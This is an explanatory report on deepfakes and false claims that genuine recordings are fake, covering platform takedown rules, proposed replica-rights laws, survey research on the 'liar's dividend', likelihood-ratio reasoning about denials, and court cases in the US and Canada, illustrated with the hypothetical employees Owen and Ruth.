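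The notice has to show that the recording is illegal, and a false recording isn't automatically illegal. If Ruth lived in Ireland, she would need to explain that the video defames her or breaks another law, and her travel records would support this. If she wrote only that the video is a deepfake, the platform would have to work out which law applies.

If a larger platform refuses, she has at least six months to appeal through its free internal complaints system. The platform may not leave that appeal to software alone, as happened in the Kurdistan case. She can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, which normally has 90 days to decide and costs the user little or nothing. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the decision. The person who posted the video has the same rights of appeal if the platform removes it.

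### Proposed rights over a face and a voice

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a bill in the US Congress, would help Owen more than existing law does by giving people rights over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee sent it to the full Senate on June 24, 2026. At that point, it still needed to pass both chambers.

According to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, from Senator Blackburn's office, the bill would make people liable for distributing an unauthorized replica, and platforms liable for hosting one if they know the person depicted did not authorize it. The bill excludes some uses, including news reporting, parody and criticism.

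Earlier drafts of the NO FAKES Act gave people no formal way to contest a removal, and open internet groups criticized them for this (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*). The 2026 version would let the poster file a counter-notice saying that the platform removed the material by mistake, or that the replica was authorized or falls within an exclusion (Holland & Knight, 2026). The platform would then restore the material unless somebody filed a lawsuit within 14 days. Knowingly filing a false counter-notice would cost at least $25,000.

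Owen could therefore get the clip removed quickly if somebody posted it, but if the poster insisted it was genuine, he would have to sue within two weeks to keep it down. That is little time to find a lawyer, and he would still have little evidence that the clip is fake. The penalty might deter the person who made the clip, but not someone who sincerely believed it was real.

Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025, as an amendment to copyright law. It would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice shared without their consent, except for parody and satire. The government planned for the law to apply from March 31, 2026, but anyone relying on it should check what parliament has enacted. The proposed right covers only imitations, so a platform that received a complaint about Owen's clip would still have to decide whether the clip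 was genuine.

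## False claims of fakery and what they cost honest people

Someone who really did tell a colleague to deceive the auditors can fill in the same complaint form as Owen and deny the recording in the same words. In their 2019 article on deepfakes, Chesney and Citron called the advantage this gives a guilty person the "liar's dividend". Teaching people to watch for fakes helps victims, but it also helps liars, because people who know how easy faking is will doubt genuine recordings too. Chesney and Citron therefore expected the liar's dividend to grow as people learned about deepfakes.

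People falsely dismissed recordings as fake before today's tools existed. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) cites Jim Fouts, a Michigan mayor who was recorded making derogatory remarks about women and Black people. He called the recordings "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. The paper also describes a case in Gabon, where a video showed the president looking healthy and a claim that it was a deepfake helped to spur a failed coup.

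False claims of fakery harm two groups of honest people. When people who have been impersonated truthfully call a recording fake, they sound just like those who are lying. People who hold genuine recordings, perhaps of police violence or abuse at home, have to spend more time and money getting anyone to accept the recordings as real.

### Whether the public rewards a false denial

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each main party, made an offensive remark. Most then saw a reply the researchers had written for the politician. In one version, the politician claimed that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation around, and in another, the politician blamed opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend,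 vote for and donate to the politician.

The table gives the gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Political psychologists usually consider 0.1 small and 0.2 medium. The gains are relative to a politician who said nothing, except in the third study.

| Fieldwork | Participants | How they learned of the scandal | Gain from falsely claiming misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
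| February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Text: 0.15 to 0.19. Video: no clear gain |
| Spring 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Borderline (0.08) for "nobody can know", clear for blaming opponents |
| October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | 0.10 more than an apology |
| November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | Text: 0.21 to 0.24. Video: 0.14 for blaming opponents, otherwise no clear gain |
| November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | Clear for both replies |

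In the first study, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim of misinformation. The false claims reduced opposition even among supporters of the other party.

An employer cares less about support than about whether the person said the words. The last study asked participants whether the politician "really said" them. When the politician didn't reply, 44% believed so, compared with 35% or 36% after a false claim. But three of the earlier studies had asked a vaguer question about belief and found no significant change. Some participants may have thought the politician said the words and supported them more anyway, perhaps because they liked someone standing up to the media.

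Blaming misinformation may also work little better than an ordinary lie. In the third study, politicians who simply denied the remark did slightly worse than those who blamed misinformation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In the spring 2021 study, the gain disappeared when participants also saw a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim. This is promising, but the gain without the fact-check was only 0.08, so the result is weak evidence about whether a fact-check could undo a larger one.

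The finding that video is hard to deny is the most likely to be out of date. The fieldwork ended in November 2022, before the public could generate realistic video with matching speech. The share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes had already fallen from 22% in the first study to 8% in the fourth. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), the same researchers suggest that false claims could become more effective against video as awareness grows. The tendency to dismiss genuine video that Wang, Cerrone and Sevier reported in 2026 is consistent with this, although their study did not test denials. None of the five experiments used audio alone, so they don't show how people would react to a clip like Owen's.

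Viewers who ignore a guilty person's denial of a genuine video will probably also ignore an innocent person's denial of a fake one, such as Ruth's, because the two cases look the same to them. Schiff and colleagues note that there may be no "truth-teller's dividend" either.

### What a denial is worth

Suppose everyone who is impersonated denies the recording, and a share *d* of the people who were truly recorded deny theirs as well. The likelihood ratio of a denial is then:

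1 / *d*

For a manager who initially puts the chance of a fake at 20%, it works out as follows:

| Truly recorded people who deny it (*d*) | Likelihood ratio of a denial | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |

Each additional liar makes every honest denial less convincing. If *d* rises from 0.1 to 0.9, Owen's denial leaves his manager only 22% confident that the recording is fake, instead of 71%.

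Owen isn't necessarily worse off than he would have been before voice cloning, though. A manager in 2010 might have put the chance of a fake at 1%, and a denial with a likelihood ratio of 10 would have raised that to only 9%. Deepfakes make an honest denial more plausible from the start, but false denials by liars reduce that benefit.

Owen should still deny the recording promptly, because silence can hurt far more than a denial helps. If 1 in 100 impersonated people stayed silent and 10 in 100 people who were really recorded did, silence would lower the manager's estimate of the chance that the recording is fake from 20% to about 2%. A manager who knows that a lawyer told Owen to say nothing should give the silence much less weight.

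The value of *d* also depends on how easily someone could expose the lie. Ruth's video shows two colleagues listening to her. If it were genuine, either of them could confirm it, so fewer guilty people would risk denying it. If only 40% would deny it, her denial has a ratio of 2.5 and raises her employer's estimate to 38%. Nobody else appears in Owen's clip, so a guilty person could deny it with little fear of contradiction.

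### Tesla declines to say whether it was Musk

Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla Model X hit a concrete barrier in California, and his family sued the company. They wanted to use a video of a 2016 technology conference at which Elon Musk said that two Tesla models could already drive themselves more safely than a person. According to Michigan Public's *People are trying to claim real videos are deepfakes* (2023), Tesla's lawyers answered that Musk, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes, although the video had been on YouTube for nearly seven years.

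That answer was even weaker than a denial, because Tesla never said Musk had not spoken the words. Nayak and O'Kane (2023) report in *Elon Musk's lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety could be deepfakes* that Tesla's lawyer told the judge the company did not mean to suggest the videos were deepfakes and had raised the issue because "we're living in a world today where these things exist". Deepfakes exist whether or not a particular video is genuine, so their existence is not evidence either way (it has a likelihood ratio of 1). The upload date was excellent evidence that the video was genuine, because it came before face-swapping software reached the public in late 2017.

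Judge Evette Pennypacker called Tesla's position "deeply troubling", reasoning that it would let any famous person say anything in public and then hide behind the possibility of a deepfake. In April 2023 she ordered Musk to testify under oath for up to three hours, by video from Texas. The family's lawyers could ask only whether he was the person in the recordings, not what he had meant. She refused to penalize Tesla, however, and the family's lawyer said the dispute had already taken a great deal of effort. A claim of fakery can therefore burden the other side even when it fails.

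Ruth can avoid looking like Tesla by making a specific claim that somebody could prove false, such as "I did not say this, and I was in Denver," instead of one that nobody could, such as "It could be a deepfake."

### Two clips of an Indian minister

In April 2023, two short audio clips spread in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In them, a voice that sounded like Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, the state's finance minister, accused members of his own party of corruption. The minister said the clips were fabricated. Sam Gregory's account of an Indian politician's leaked audio, described earlier, is about this dispute.

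Analysts disagreed about the first clip, which was short and of poor quality, and some thought someone might have tampered with it. They were more confident that the second clip, which Rajan also denied, was authentic.

Somebody who wants to damage a politician could release a genuine recording alongside a doctored one, and the politician could then use flaws in the doctored one to discredit the genuine one. Fair judges therefore have to assess each clip separately. Doubt about one is relevant to the other only so far as they share a source. If the same anonymous person supplied both and one proves fake, the other deserves less trust but could still be genuine.

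### A mother accused of making a deepfake

In a Pennsylvania case, a claim of fakery harmed the alleged forger. In March 2021, prosecutors announced charges against Raffaela Spone, accusing her of using manipulated media to harass other girls on her daughter's cheerleading team. The best-known item was a video that appeared to show one of the girls vaping. The girl and the police said the video was altered, and news outlets around the world repeated the claim with little challenge.

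Experts soon doubted that the video was a deepfake. The Daily Dot reports that the police had never found the supposed deepfake itself. They had only a phone recording of the video playing on what looked like a laptop, and the officer who arrested Spone said he had relied on his "naked eye" to judge it fake. According to the Daily Dot, the district attorney had seemed to suggest at a press conference that investigators analyzed the metadata. A recording of a screen would not have preserved the original's metadata.

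Prosecutors later backed away from the deepfake claim, but by the time a jury convicted Spone of harassment in 2022, she was widely known as the "deepfake mom". The conviction was over anonymous messages, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the video was fake.

The officer's judgment was weak evidence, because people did poorly when researchers asked them to tell real media from fake. He was wrong to treat a denial and his own impression as proof. Unlike Ruth, someone accused of making a fake needs evidence that the recording is genuine: the native file, the earliest post, or a witness to the scene. A manager who accepts "that's a deepfake" too readily may wrong a colleague who only passed on a genuine recording.

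### Acts that cost a liar more

Pennypacker's order put Musk in a position where a lie would have been dangerous. An impersonated person can volunteer for something similar. The most useful acts are ones that cost an honest person little but expose a liar to a serious risk. Their value depends on how many people in each group would do them, as in these invented figures for a manager who begins at 20%:

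| Act | Impersonated people who would do it | Truly recorded people who would do it | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny the recording | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Deny it under oath | 90% | 45% | 2 | 33% |
| Ask a neutral examiner to inspect the device that made the recording | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| Hand over a phone that should hold traces of the conversation | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |

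These ratios apply only to the offer, before anyone learns the result. You also can't multiply them together, because a liar willing to commit perjury is more likely than other liars to bluff about a phone.

An oath has some force, as Burnley's refusal to swear to his denial suggests. But perjury prosecutions are rare, and a sworn statement that goes only to an employer may carry no legal risk. As more managers expect sworn statements, more liars will sign them, and the ratio will fall toward 1.

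Asking for the original device to be examined should keep its value for longer, because a liar's request may be granted and the examination could expose the lie. Ruth has little to fear from an examination of her colleague's phone, but someone who really spoke in that meeting room would dread it.

Handing over a phone supports a denial only if the phone could contradict it. If a stranger recorded Owen, his phone would hold no trace of the recording, so he could hand it over safely even if he were guilty. If 50% of guilty people would do so, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the manager's estimate rises only to 23%. The offer is stronger evidence if the sender claims that Owen left a voicemail, because his phone and his account should both show any such call.

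### Innocent people with nothing to hand over

A manager who gives credit for handing over a phone may also penalize people who don't. With the figures in the table, 40% of impersonated people and 90% of people in real recordings would keep their phones. The likelihood ratio for keeping a phone is therefore 0.44, which lowers the estimated chance that the recording is fake from 20% to 10%.

That would be unfair to many innocent people. A doctor or lawyer may have a duty to protect what is on the phone. Someone hiding from an abusive partner may have good reason not to let a stranger copy their messages and locations. Others share a phone or replaced theirs before the dispute began.

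A fair manager should ask why a person has nothing to offer. If Owen's phone broke a month before the clip appeared, he could not hand it over whether he was innocent or guilty, so its absence has a ratio of 1. If he wiped it the day after the clip appeared, a ratio well below 1 is reasonable. Refusing for privacy reasons falls between these, and the manager can test that explanation by suggesting a less intrusive check, such as having a neutral person look only at one morning's call history.

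This protects people without records from an unfair penalty but gives them no evidence. Owen may be left with a sworn denial and a ratio of about 2.

### How courts discourage empty claims

Mitchell, who reviewed cases for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website, writes that American judges have handled unsupported claims of fakery inconsistently. In *Valenti v. Dfinity*, a plaintiff offered an expert report alleging that videos of their lawyer were deepfakes. The court did not accept the claim and took it as a further sign that the lawyer was putting their own interests ahead of those of the people they represented.

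Other judges have been more permissive. At the trial of Guy Reffitt over the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, the defense asked an FBI agent whether somebody could have used AI to manipulate a video of him. The judge allowed the questions even though the defense could offer no support for the theory. Reffitt was found guilty anyway. At Kyle Rittenhouse's trial in Wisconsin, the defense objected that zooming in on an iPad video would use AI to alter it. The judge put the burden on the prosecution to show otherwise through an expert. The prosecution had none ready, so it could not zoom in.

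The Rittenhouse ruling shows how easily a technical objection can succeed. After the defense objected in one sentence, the prosecution needed a specialist on short notice to respond. Mitchell recommends that judges remind lawyers of Model Rule 3.1, an ethics rule that lets them raise an issue only if it has a basis in law and fact. Judges can also issue standing orders that require a pretrial hearing and bar lawyers from making baseless claims of AI manipulation in front of the jury.

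Canada's criminal courts have reached a similar position. In *R. v. Medow*, a man faced charges that included impersonating a police officer and assaulting one during a traffic stop. CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026) explains that an officer's body camera and the camera in his car had both recorded the encounter. The accused suggested somebody had altered the footage as part of a police conspiracy to frame him.

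Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson (2026) report in *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* that Justice Brock Jones accepted without further proof that realistic deepfakes are widespread and hard to spot, but declined to infer that anyone had altered this footage. Because there was a second camera, a forger would have had to change both recordings consistently. Jones did not treat all claims of fakery as frivolous, and he warned courts not to let the hearing on whether digital evidence is authentic become "meaningless" as fakes improve.

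The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance of October 2026 takes the same approach. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that the guidance is not binding and creates no new law. It tells judges neither to accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor to ignore it. A challenge needs evidence, such as unexplained edits, a gap in the file's history, a missing original, or a motive to fabricate. The guidance cites *Medow* and *R. v. Cheng*, a 2025 Ontario decision in which the court agreed that courts should be careful about how much weight they give electronic records because the records could have been manipulated.

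*Cheng* points to a useful middle course, in which a judge admits a recording but gives it little weight.

Canada has little experience with actual fakes. In Mach (2026), *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules*, lawyer Emily Hazlett says most of the country's deepfake cases so far have been criminal cases in which the accused disputed credible evidence. She adds that a successful deepfake is one that nobody detects, so a judge who has seen ten baseless claims of fakery and no proven fake should not assume that every such claim is baseless.

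### Who pays for a high threshold

Requiring evidence before a court investigates a claim of fakery deters liars, but it may also shut out impersonated people who can't afford an expert. A low threshold hurts poor people too. Riana Pfefferkorn, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told NPR that if juries come to expect elaborate proof that a recording is genuine, guilty people can exploit that expectation to drive up the other side's legal costs. A tenant with a real recording of a landlord's threats might then be unable to use it.

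A hypothetical set of 1,000 damaging recordings, 200 of them fake, illustrates the trade-off. All 200 people who were impersonated say their recordings are fake, and so do 720 of the 800 people who were really recorded.

| What a court requires before it investigates | Impersonated people who qualify | Liars who qualify | Impersonated people shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare denial | 200 | 720 | 0 |
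| Evidence that usually takes an expert or good records | 140 | 72 | 60 |
| A sworn, specific account and any one concrete reason for doubt | 180 | 144 | 20 |

If a bare denial were enough to start an investigation, 78% of investigations would concern genuine recordings. The strict rule cuts investigations from 920 to 212 but turns away 60 innocent people. The moderate rule would accept 40 of those people, but it would also add 72 investigations that only help liars.

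Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on how much time and money an investigation takes. It clearly is if the judge's first step is to order the proponent to produce the native file and say who made the recording, which might take an hour. It is much less so if every investigation requires two experts and tens of thousands of dollars. Courts should therefore require little before ordering cheap steps, and more before ordering expensive ones. Most of the federal judges surveyed in January 2026 seem open to this, since they called for expert evidence at the outset in only 3% of their answers.

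The Canadian guidance also encourages parties to preserve and disclose native files early. It is less helpful on detectors, which it describes as useful for screening but not reliable enough to decide whether something is real. A party who relies on one should have an expert explain its method and error rates, which again means paying for an expert. The free tool that Maura Grossman's team is building should eventually help, since it is intended for people without lawyers as well as for court staff, according to Canadian Lawyer's *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*. But Loriggio reports that the two-year project is only about halfway done, so nobody should set a threshold today on the assumption that the tool will work.

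New rules may settle some of this in Ontario. The province's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text ready in November 2026, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

The most valuable part of the Canadian guidance for Owen is its advice that judges ask who is bringing the recording forward and whether that person can say it shows what really happened. Someone who can say only "I received this video from another person" hasn't shown that its contents are true, so a judge may give it less weight. Owen's manager received the clip from an anonymous stranger, so nobody has yet vouched for it. Owen can point that out at no cost, without an expert, a record of his movements, or a detector.
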